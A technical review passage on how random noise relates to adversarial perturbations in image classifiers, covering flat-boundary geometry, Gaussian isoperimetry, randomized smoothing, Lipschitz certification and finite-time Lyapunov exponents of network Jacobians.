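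Networks seem to have such directions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, shows slices of the input space near an image. The boundary is strongly curved in some slices, flat in others, and very far away in one along two random directions. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) links the curved directions to universal perturbations, which are single changes that alter the decision on many images. If the boundary bends towards many inputs along the same directions, a small universal perturbation exists in the space those directions span. Noise concentrated in these directions could be much more harmful than ordinary Gaussian noise of equal length.

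Franceschi and colleagues use a local condition that does not require a smooth boundary. It requires two parallel planes, one on each side of the nearest boundary point, to enclose the boundary throughout the region that the noise reaches. If the planes lie at distances (1 − γ)ρ and (1 + γ)ρ from the input, the bounds for a flat boundary change by at most the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ. The condition allows the sharp kinks that many networks have, but it fails in the ball example, where the boundary bends by the full distance ρ.

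The argument can fail even when the boundaries are perfectly flat, if there are enough of them. Suppose that 100 flat boundaries, each with a different rival class, lie 2σ from an input in mutually perpendicular directions. For any one boundary, 97.7% of noise draws stay on the input's side, but only about 10% stay on the input's side of all 100. The nearest boundary is still 2σ away, so the adversary's task is no easier than with one boundary. The guarantees of Fawzi and colleagues weaken with the number of classes for a related reason. Isoperimetry and smoothing link noise to distance in ways that don't depend on flatness.

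### When the noise favours some directions

The formula Φ(−ρ/σ) assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Franceschi and colleagues also analyse Gaussian noise whose coordinates differ in strength or are correlated. For a flat boundary, σ then becomes the standard deviation of the noise along the shortest route to the boundary, which can range from zero to the noise's root-mean-square length.

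In the example with bright lines, suppose that a flickering lamp adds the same random amount to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.002. In each draw, the changes all push the sum of the pixels in the same direction, as the adversary's did, and the classifier mislabels an image in about 16% of draws. Independent noise of the same strength per pixel would cause an error only in a draw 50 standard deviations from the mean, which in effect never happens. The √d advantage therefore holds only when the noise has no special relation to what the classifier uses.

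Franceschi and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption on about 30,000 ImageNet photographs, adding noise only to nearly white pixels. For most images, the amount of noise needed to change VGG-19's decision in 15% of draws was between ½√d and 2√d times the adversarial distance, as predicted. Images with many white pixels sometimes needed more noise than the upper limit. The researchers suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the direction of the boundary is not random with respect to this noise.

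### How the choice of norm changes the factor

The comparison also depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. Franceschi and colleagues draw noise uniformly from a ball in some norm, find the radius at which it changes a given share of decisions, and divide that radius by the adversarial distance in the same norm. In the Euclidean norm, this ratio is always of order √d. In the maximum norm, it is of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates and ‖w‖₂ is its Euclidean length.

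This ratio equals √d if the classifier weighs every pixel equally, and about 0.8√d for a typical random w. If the classifier uses a single pixel, the ratio is 1, because changing the other pixels doesn't help an adversary. Uniform noise only 5% larger than the adversary's change in the maximum norm then alters the decision in about 2.4% of draws. The same classifier keeps its √d advantage in the Euclidean norm, since noise in the ignored pixels adds to the noise's length.

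The factor is larger for the norm that adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. Most noise in a ball of this norm is sparse, with a few large changes and many small ones. For a random w, the factor is about √(2d ln d), or 222 for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 55 in the Euclidean norm.

Franceschi and colleagues checked these predictions on a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. They searched for the radius at which uniform noise changed 1.5% of decisions and used the results to set one constant in their formula. With the same constant, the formula also closely predicted the robustness of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs across the norms tested. This is good evidence that a flat boundary is a useful approximation for that network, though testing 200 photographs at one rate of changed decisions can't show how often the approximation fails.

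The formula also applies to rounding an image to fewer brightness levels, which changes each pixel by up to half the step between levels. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it puts the tolerable step at about 315 times the maximum-norm distance to the boundary. If an adversary could change an image's label by shifting each pixel by a tenth of a grey level, on the scale from 0 to 255, the image should therefore keep its label when reduced to 8 levels. In a test on 8,000 ImageNet photographs, most kept their label at 8 levels (three bits) despite visible distortion.

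### A model in which every input is vulnerable

The results so far start from one input near a boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, asked whether a whole population of inputs could be easy to classify, robust to noise and vulnerable to an adversary at the same time. Their published version (2024) extended the theory and the experiments.

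The basic model has two classes, each filling a ball of radius 1. A flat boundary runs midway between the two centres, for example 0.05 from each. In two or three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely and the classifier would do little better than guess. In many dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre, so most inputs lie about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side.

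If the inputs are spread evenly through the balls and d = 3,072, the classifier is right at least 98.9% of the time, and at least 98.9% of inputs have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 0.1. An adversary can find the best direction from the gradient of the training loss, which here points straight across the boundary. The same perturbation tends to work on other inputs of the same class, since they all face the same flat boundary.

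When d = 150,528, as in a typical ImageNet photograph, random perturbations of length up to 2.5 cause errors on at most about two in ten million inputs, even though 2.5 is 50 times the distance from each centre to the boundary. This protection depends heavily on dimension. When d = 3,072, the same noise would cause errors on about 15% of inputs.

The assumption about the data is strong because the density of inputs can be at most a constant factor A times that of an even spread, so each class must fill at least 1/A of its ball. Photographs are far from meeting this condition, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, whereas a point drawn evenly from a ball looks like static. The 2023 version allowed a much larger factor, Aᵈ, but its guarantees then fail for large d unless A is extremely close to 1.

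Sutton and colleagues also prove results for arbitrary data and for boundaries that aren't flat, as long as the boundary's slope relative to a plane never exceeds some limit. Their bound on errors under noise can be small only if most inputs are further from the plane than that limit multiplied by the length of the noise. If the noise is 28 times as long as an input's distance from the plane, the boundary must rise or fall by less than one unit for every 28 along the plane. The extension therefore covers gentle warping, but not a boundary that can bend all the way to the input within reach of the noise.

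The published paper also includes a model in which noise does reveal the weakness. Each class fills half a ball, and the two halves meet at their flat faces with no gap. The noise is drawn evenly from a ball of the same radius. An input changes class if the noise pushes it towards the boundary and far enough to cross. The noise pushes towards the boundary half the time, and half of those pushes are far enough, because the distance the input moves towards the boundary has the same distribution as its starting distance from it. The flip rate is therefore exactly 25% in every dimension.

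The √d factor still applies to each input in this model, but the typical distance to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so the two effects cancel. High dimension therefore protects a classifier against noise of a fixed length only if typical inputs keep some distance from the boundary as d grows.

### Random draws around real images

Sutton and colleagues compared random and adversarial perturbations on four collections of images. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (grey images of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes. They attacked each correctly classified image along the gradient of the loss and recorded the smallest change that caused a misclassification. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that change's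 length.

The table gives their results on images not used for training. The columns for random noise count vulnerable images on which at least one of the 2,000 draws changed the decision, so their values are much higher than flip rates. The last column gives the value a flat boundary would produce at ten times the attack's length, if the attack's length were the true distance to the boundary.

| Images | Attack works | Noise 2× | Noise 5× | Noise 10× | Flat boundary, 10× |
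|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (d = 784) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 99% |
| Traffic signs (d = 2,700) | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (d = 150,528) | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% | practically 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 (d = 150,528) | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% | practically 0 |

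Random noise is a poor way to find these weaknesses. Even at five times the length of a successful attack, 2,000 random draws failed to change the decision on most of the vulnerable images. Even on the other images, few draws succeeded. In one CIFAR-10 example at ten times the attack's length, 4.15% of the draws changed the decision on a picture of a cat, and 0.2% on a picture of an aeroplane.

The flat-boundary values are nevertheless badly wrong. On CIFAR-10, at least one noise draw changed the predicted class for 40.6% of the vulnerable images, while a flat boundary would allow almost none. The attacks may have been longer than necessary, since the gradient need not point along the shortest route to the boundary. If the true distance were about 60% of the attack's length, a flat boundary would produce at least one flip in 2,000 draws about half the time. For the cat, the distance would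 have to be about 31%. Alternatively, the boundary may bend towards these images. The published results do not separate the two explanations.

On Fashion-MNIST the discrepancy is in the opposite direction. If the boundary were flat, noise ten times as long as the attack should have changed the decision at least once on about 99% of the vulnerable images, but it did so on only 57.4%. Overlong attacks cannot explain this, because the boundary is never further away than the length of a successful attack. For many of these images, the boundary must therefore bend away within the region the noise covers.

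## What do errors under random noise reveal about adversarial weakness?

For a flat decision boundary, the flip rate under Gaussian noise and the distance to the boundary determine each other, so a tester can calculate the distance from the flip rate without running an attack. Real boundaries aren't flat, but part of this inference holds for boundaries of any shape, and one defence against adversarial perturbations uses that part to guarantee robustness.

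### From an error rate to a distance

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that image classifiers fail under noise so often that we should expect adversarial examples to lie close to the original inputs. They define the error set as every input the classifier labels wrongly, and assume that noise doesn't change the true label. A noise test estimates how often an input falls in this set after random noise is added, while an adversary looks for the point in the set nearest to the original input.

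If the boundary is flat and noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 0.23. In the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, typical noise at this level has length 38.8, about 167 times the distance to the nearest error.

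### Errors near the noisy copies

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption of flatness. Its oldest relative concerns areas in the plane: among all fields of a given area, a circular one needs the shortest fence. In the Gaussian version, the error set takes the place of the field, and the probability μ that noise lands in it takes the place of the area. Suppose we widen the error set by adding every input within a distance ε of it. For a given μ, the widened set gains the least probability if the original set is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For any classifier, therefore,

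share of noisy copies within ε of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The right-hand side equals one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. No training method can avoid this without lowering the error rate. Scattering the errors in many small pockets would only bring them closer to the typical noisy copy.

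*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) had already proved a link between error rate and the average distance to the nearest error, but only for a synthetic dataset. Such proofs depend on knowing exactly how the inputs are distributed, and nobody has that information for photographs. Ford and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the inequality to noisy copies of one photograph. The tester chooses the distribution of these copies, so it is known exactly.

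The guarantee applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph. A classifier could be right about every input within 38.96 of an ImageNet photograph and wrong about everything further away. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 38.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so roughly 1% of draws would cause an error. The median noisy copy would be only 0.16 from an error, but an adversary starting from the clean photograph would have to move 38.96. Real networks probably don't behave like this, but only measurements can show how close their errors are to clean photographs.

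### Measurements on the networks of 2019

Ford and colleagues made those measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training and some trained on noisy images. One CIFAR-10 network had undergone adversarial training, in which a search algorithm finds harmful perturbations and the network learns to classify the perturbed images correctly.

For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the error nearest to the clean image. This method repeatedly moves an input in a direction that increases the loss and returns it to the permitted region whenever it leaves. They grouped the images in fifties and took medians, and most groups lay close to the line expected for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most from this line, and its errors were further away than expected.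 The search may not find the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

Medians also hide large differences between images. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled it "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. If the boundary with "miniature poodle" were flat, the nearest input with that label would be about 0.25 away, and an attack found one at 0.19. Another attack, which could aim for any wrong label, found an input labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, noise would have produced that label in about 38% of draws. The flat-boundary formula therefore predicts typical distances in these networks fairly well, but it is not a safe estimate for any one image. The mismatches that Sutton and colleagues later found when they compared random draws with attacks are consistent with this.

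In their second experiment, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, to which the inequality applies, and searched for the nearest error to each copy. For all five networks, the median distances were already close to the largest that the inequality allows. To push errors much further from noisy inputs, a designer would therefore have to make the network more accurate under noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances, mainly by lowering the error rate under noise.

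Lowering that rate to almost zero is difficult. One CIFAR-10 network, trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.15, correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Another network was trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.1. For about 40% of its test images, at least one in 1,000 noisy copies caused an error, so at least half of the noisy copies of each such image lay within a distance of 0.31 from an error.

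### Why an error-free noise test is not proof of safety

Finding no errors under random noise does not show that adversarial errors are far away. If a test of 1,000 draws finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, and at σ = 0.1 that rate would put at least half of the noisy copies within 0.27 of an error. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the median distance can exceed 5. That rate is too low to measure, since confirming it by sampling would take about three quadrillion error-free draws.

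Even an error rate that low would allow the nearest error to be far away but would not guarantee it, because the inequality sets only an upper limit on the distance. Suppose a classifier is wrong throughout a ball of radius 0.1 whose centre is 0.2 from a CIFAR-10 photograph, and right everywhere else. An adversary can reach the ball with a change of length 0.1. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5 and practically never lands in the ball, so no feasible number of draws would reveal the weakness. A noise test can therefore give evidence of nearby errors but cannot rule them out.

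### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gets round this problem by replacing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, asks the original classifier for a label each time, and returns the most common answer. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

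R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. With p = 97.7% and σ = 0.25, the certified radius R is 0.5.

An adversary who shifts the input by δ also shifts the centre of the noise by δ. In their proof, Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that give the winning class a share p at the original input, and find the one that gives it the smallest share at the shifted input. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. In the example, the winning share falls at worst to 78.8% for a shift of 0.3 and to 50% for a shift of 0.5, where the class may lose its majority.

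The numbers match those for the CIFAR-10 photograph that lay 0.5 from a flat boundary, where noise with σ = 0.25 changed the decision in 2.3% of draws. The conclusion about that photograph depended on the boundary being flat, but the radius here holds for any boundary because a flat one is the worst case.

The formula above treats all losing votes as votes for a single rival. With more than two classes, using the runner-up's actual share can give a larger radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the winner and the runner-up. At σ = 0.25, if the winner has 60% and the runner-up only 10%, the radius is 0.19, compared with 0.06 from the two-class formula. Cohen and colleagues prove that no method could certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

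The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the original. Suppose again that a photograph has a small ball of errors nearby. If an adversary moves the photograph into the ball, the original classifier fails, but the voting classifier is still correct because the noisy copies it votes on land far outside the ball and almost all receive the correct label. An operator who certifies the voting classifier but runs the original to save time therefore has no guarantee. The exception is a linear classifier with two classes, for which voting changes no decisions and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

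A certified answer may also be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, points out that if a classifier is confidently wrong, its certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Even this measure can mislead. As *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) notes, a classifier that gives every input the same label can certify all its correct answers at every radius, so researchers need to report ordinary accuracy as well.

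### What a certificate costs

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares of a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and then 100,000 new ones to count its votes. They calculate a lower limit for p from this count, which is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, and use it in the formula for the radius. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

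The number of draws limits the radius that can be certified, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer and so has an infinite true radius. If all 100,000 draws give the same answer, the lower limit for p is 99.993% and the certified radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. With 1,000 draws the maximum is 2.5σ, and raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million draws.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a graphics processor of the time, and they certified a sample of 500. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 validation images at that rate would take over 1,500 processor-hours. Taking a vote without certifying the result is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, the vote took 0.15 seconds and was right on 65% of images, but it was too close on another 12%, so the procedure abstained. An adversary can cause such abstentions by moving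 an input almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

The larger cost is accuracy. The base network, a ResNet-50 that had trained on noisy images, gave these results on ImageNet:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

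An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, so even the smallest of these noise levels lowered accuracy by about nine points. A perturbation of length 1 could change 100 pixel values by 25 grey levels each, or 1,000 values by 8. The certificates therefore cover changes that are small for a whole photograph, although a change of that length can be visible if it falls on a few pixels.

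### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Randomized smoothing requires the original classifier to recognize very noisy images, which a network trained only on clean images usually can't do. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a network's certified accuracy drops sharply as a result. Training on noise helps, but it can lower accuracy on clean images.

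Diffusion-denoised smoothing uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before it is classified. The theorem still applies because it makes no assumption about the original classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can count as one classifier. Researchers can therefore use a strong existing network. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

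However, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so its output differs from the clean images the classifier was trained on. They search for noise draws whose denoised images the classifier handles worst, then train it on those images. They report the best certified accuracy to date against Euclidean perturbations on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their method improves the votes but still requires them, and each vote takes a pass through both the denoiser and the classifier.

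The trade-off between noise level and accuracy also remains in *CEAR* (2026), which smooths a group of networks together. More noise again extends the certificates to larger radii but lowers certified accuracy at small ones. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports a related trade-off, in which letting five denoised versions of the image vote instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. A larger certificate requires a stronger majority, and the extra votes strengthen the majority on easy images without making hard images easier to classify.

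Other work reduces the computation needed for sampling, which Lin and colleagues say usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input. Their method runs the original classifier once, approximates the network as linear around the input, and calculates how noise would spread its scores. It then samples from the resulting distribution of class probabilities, which takes far less computation than running the network again. They report that this cuts computation per input nearly tenfold and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices.

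They argue that the certificates remain valid, but their confidence limit accounts only for random variation in the draws from the approximate distribution, not for the error of the approximation. For the approximation to hold for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25, the network would have to be nearly linear over a distance of about 14. If it curves within that distance, the calculated radius could be too large.

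A Lipschitz constant can also certify a classifier without using noise. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by some distance moves the vector of scores by at most L times that distance. An input with score margin m then has a certified radius of m/(√2 L). With L = 1 and a margin of 0.71, the radius is 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both m and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. One pass through the network gives both the decision and the certificate, and the guarantee covers the network itself, with no sampling error.

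A useful value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid value, but for 20 layers with a limit of 2 each, it is about a million, which is too large to be useful. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose limit is 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and shifts parts of the image sideways to combine information from neighbouring positions.

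Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters, and report a gain of up to 8% in certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks at radius 1 on ImageNet. This comparison doesn't show whether the design also beats the best denoised smoothing. For a system that must answer quickly, though, needing only a single pass may matter more than a few points of certified accuracy.

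### Does one kind of robustness bring the other?

If nearby errors and errors under noise are two signs of the same weakness, a training method that reduces one should often reduce the other. Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks on a set of corrupted images, averaging their accuracy over five severities:

| Training | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Fog | Low contrast | All corruptions |
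|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 53.3% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 80.9% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 91.8% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 58.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise by 23.5 points, although the network had never trained on random noise. Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, but less than adversarial training did. Both methods made the network worse on foggy and low-contrast images, so neither gives general robustness to altered images.

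Noise training can help much less when noisy images are also slightly compressed. When Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise directly to ImageNet images, noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the benchmark's published noisy images, which have slight JPEG compression, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%.

Handwritten digits are a clear exception to the pattern that adversarial training also improves robustness to noise. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 78.2% of digits with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that the adversarially trained network appears to have learned to threshold its pixels, treating each as either black or white. If the threshold is at 0.5, an adversary who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push a black pixel across it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3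 has no such limit and pushes about 5% of black pixels across.

Noise tests can still expose some defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random image resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences disrupted the gradients that attacks use, without removing the nearby errors. None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that fails this quick test deserves suspicion, but the digit network shows that a defence can fail it and still resist the attacks it was designed to stop.

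Later work supports a partial transfer of robustness from random noise to adversarial attacks. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) added random noise to networks' internal layers, shaped to match how their internal values vary when the input images contain Gaussian noise. This protected the networks from attacks about as well as internal noise modelled on adversarial images, though it did worse against one of the attacks. Robustness to one kind of non-adversarial image change mostly did not transfer to other kinds, except to a limited degree among noise and brightness changes.

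Noise can also add to the effect of adversarial training. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), combining Gaussian noise with a filter that smooths an image while preserving its edges improved resistance to attacks by more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding both to adversarial training gave 0.6% higher accuracy under attack than the previous best method, with about 35% of its training computation.

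*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports less favorable results for the same combination. Its CIFAR-10 networks were trained against attacks with a Euclidean limit, and adding a penalty based on Gaussian noise raised their accuracy under attacks with a maximum-norm limit from 7.6% to as much as 16.9%. But fewer than 2% of images withstood every attack in the test.

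Adversarial training can improve certificates that depend on noise. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.3 points at a radius of 0.05 and by 10.7 points at 0.10. At 0.20, certified accuracy was zero with or without it.

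## How is the stability of a classifier's internal dynamics measured?

The Jacobian is the basic tool for measuring how a disturbance grows or shrinks inside a network. It is the matrix of derivatives that maps a very small change in the input to the resulting change in a later state.

### The Jacobian of a layered network

Let h(0) be the input and h(k) the state after k layers. Each layer applies its own function to the state it receives:

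h(k+1) = F_k(h(k)).

Suppose the input changes by a small vector u. The first layer turns this into a change of about DF₀u, where DF₀ is the matrix of partial derivatives of F₀ at the input. The second layer multiplies that change by its own matrix of derivatives, calculated at h(1), and so on. After L layers the state has changed by about Ju, where

J = DF_{L−1} ⋯ DF₁ DF₀.

In the networks that Storm and colleagues study, each layer multiplies the state by a matrix of weights W, subtracts a threshold from each coordinate and applies the function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The derivative of such a layer is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh at each neuron. The slope is 1 when the neuron's total input is 0, but only 0.42 when it is 1 and 0.07 when it is 2, so a neuron whose output is near −1 or 1 passes on little of any disturbance. Because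 the slopes depend on the image, J differs from one image to the next even though the weights are fixed.

A tiny ball of disturbances around the input becomes an ellipsoid after L layers. The singular values of J, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, are the factors by which the ball's radius stretches or shrinks along the ellipsoid's axes, so no disturbance in the ball grows by more than a factor of s₁.

The singular values of the individual layers don't determine those of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. If the next layer does the same, J has singular values 4 and 0.25. If the next layer does the reverse, the two layers cancel and both singular values are 1. Each layer's largest singular value is 2 in both cases, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives 4 either way, which can badly overstate how sensitive a network is.

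### Growth per layer

A finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) expresses a singular value as a growth rate:

λ_i = (1/L) ln s_i.

A disturbance grows if the exponent is positive and shrinks if it is negative. If s₁ = 10 in a network with 16 layers, the largest FTLE is ln(10)/16, or about +0.144. The disturbance then grows by an average of about 15% per layer, because e^0.144 is about 1.155. The exponent is sometimes computed from the eigenvalues of JᵀJ instead. These are the squares of the singular values, so the logarithm must be halved.

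The older Lyapunov exponent, from chaos theory, is the limit of this rate as the number of steps goes to infinity. Under suitable conditions, the limit exists and is the same for almost every starting point. Li (2018), in *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to classifiers by treating the layers as an infinite sequence of transformations. Li proved that a suitable choice of weights can make the largest exponent of a tanh network arbitrarily large. Li's exponents use base-2 logarithms and squared singular values, so they are about 2.9 times as large as those defined here.

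A trained classifier has a fixed number of layers, so *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) concludes that only finite-time Lyapunov exponents (FTLEs) make sense for motion through its depth. These exponents also show testers which images lie where the network is sensitive. Storm and colleagues map the largest FTLE across the input space and find ridges where it is higher than on either side.

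At finite depth, an FTLE depends on the scales of the input and output, so its sign is meaningful only once those scales are fixed. Multiplying a network's scores by ten adds ln 10 to the logarithm of every singular value. Over 16 layers this raises every exponent by 0.144, although no decision changes, while over a million layers the increase would be negligible. Similarly, if a 16-layer network has a largest FTLE of +0.144 for pixel values from 0 to 1, the same network has −0.202 for pixel values from 0 to 255, since each unit of input is now 255 times smaller.

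The FTLE also depends on the layer at which the measurement stops. Panahi and colleagues distinguish between the last hidden state, the scores and the probabilities calculated from them. In a classifier with two classes, the probability p rises with the score at a rate of p(1 − p). Suppose that, at an input with p = 0.99, the score's derivative has length 10. If the score is reached after 17 steps, the largest FTLE there is +0.135. One step later, at the probability, the derivative has length 10 × 0.0099 = 0.099, and the FTLE is −0.128. The disturbance grows on its way to the score, then shrinks about a hundredfold in the last step because the classifier is already nearly certain. Two papers that stop at different layers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same network amplifies disturbances.

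A positive exponent also doesn't show that a network is chaotic in the usual sense. Li points out that a linear system whose state keeps growing has positive exponents but behaves simply. Chaos also requires the state to stay within bounds, so the dynamics must fold as well as stretch. Functions such as tanh keep the state bounded, but the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't. For ReLU networks, Li therefore analyzes the direction of the state and ignores its length.

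### Networks in continuous time

In a neural ODE the state x(t) follows the equation dx/dt = f(t, x). A small disturbance then follows the equation's linear approximation along the path. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* writes this as the variational equation

dY/dt = D_x f(t, x(t)) Y, with Y(0) = I,

where D_x f is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state and I is the identity matrix. The matrix Y(t) takes the place of J. If its singular values are s_i(t), the exponents are (1/t) ln s_i(t), and they measure growth per unit of time. Starting from the identity amounts to giving every direction of the input equal weight. Another starting matrix would hardly alter the infinite-time exponents but could alter the finite-time ones considerably.

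The singular values of Y(t) cannot reach zero, because the paths of a well-behaved differential equation never merge in finite time. An ordinary layer, however, can delete a direction completely. For example, a layer that reduces 784 coordinates to 20 gives at least 764 directions an exponent of minus infinity.

A computer solves the equation in short steps. With the simplest scheme, Euler's, each step of length Δt multiplies the disturbance by I + Δt D_x f. When Δt = 1, this factor is exactly the derivative of a layer in a residual network. The step length can change whether the dynamics appear stable. If f = −2.5x, the true solution shrinks every disturbance by a factor of about 12 per unit of time, giving an exponent of −2.5. An Euler step of length 1 multiplies the disturbance by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so it changes sign and grows by half, giving an exponent of +0.405. A tester who wants to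 know how the classifier behaves in use should therefore measure the exponents with the same solver and steps it runs with.

### Computing the exponents

For a small network, software can calculate J entry by entry and find its singular values, but a large network's J doesn't fit into memory. With an ImageNet photograph of 150,528 numbers as input and a hidden state of 100,000 numbers, J has 15 billion entries and takes up 60 gigabytes at four bytes each.

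The largest singular value can be computed without forming the whole matrix J. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients for training, can multiply J by a vector directly. It carries the vector forward through the layers along with the state, multiplying it by each layer's derivative in turn. This operation, called a Jacobian-vector product, takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Working backward through the layers, as in training, multiplies a vector by the transpose Jᵀ.

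Power iteration starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th stretching direction by s_i² before rescaling, so the most stretched direction soon dominates. The length of Jv then estimates s₁, and v is the input change to which the network responds most.

If s₁ = 10 and all the other singular values are 0.1, one round is practically enough. A random vector in 784 dimensions typically has about 1/28 of its length along the top direction, and after one round that part is more than 300 times as large as the rest. If s₂ is 99% of s₁, it takes about 34 rounds to halve the second direction's share relative to the first. The estimate of s₁ is barely affected, since both directions are stretched almost equally, but the direction v may be wrong. The estimate can never exceed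 s₁, so stopping too early makes a network look more stable than it is.

Finding the full set of exponents is harder, even for a small network. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) states that the product of the Jacobians rapidly becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest singular values differ too much for a computer to represent both accurately. If each of 16 layers doubles one direction and shrinks another to a fifth, the singular values of J are 65,536 and 6.6 × 10⁻¹², a ratio of 10¹⁶. Standard double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits, so rounding errors in the large value can be as large as the small value itself.

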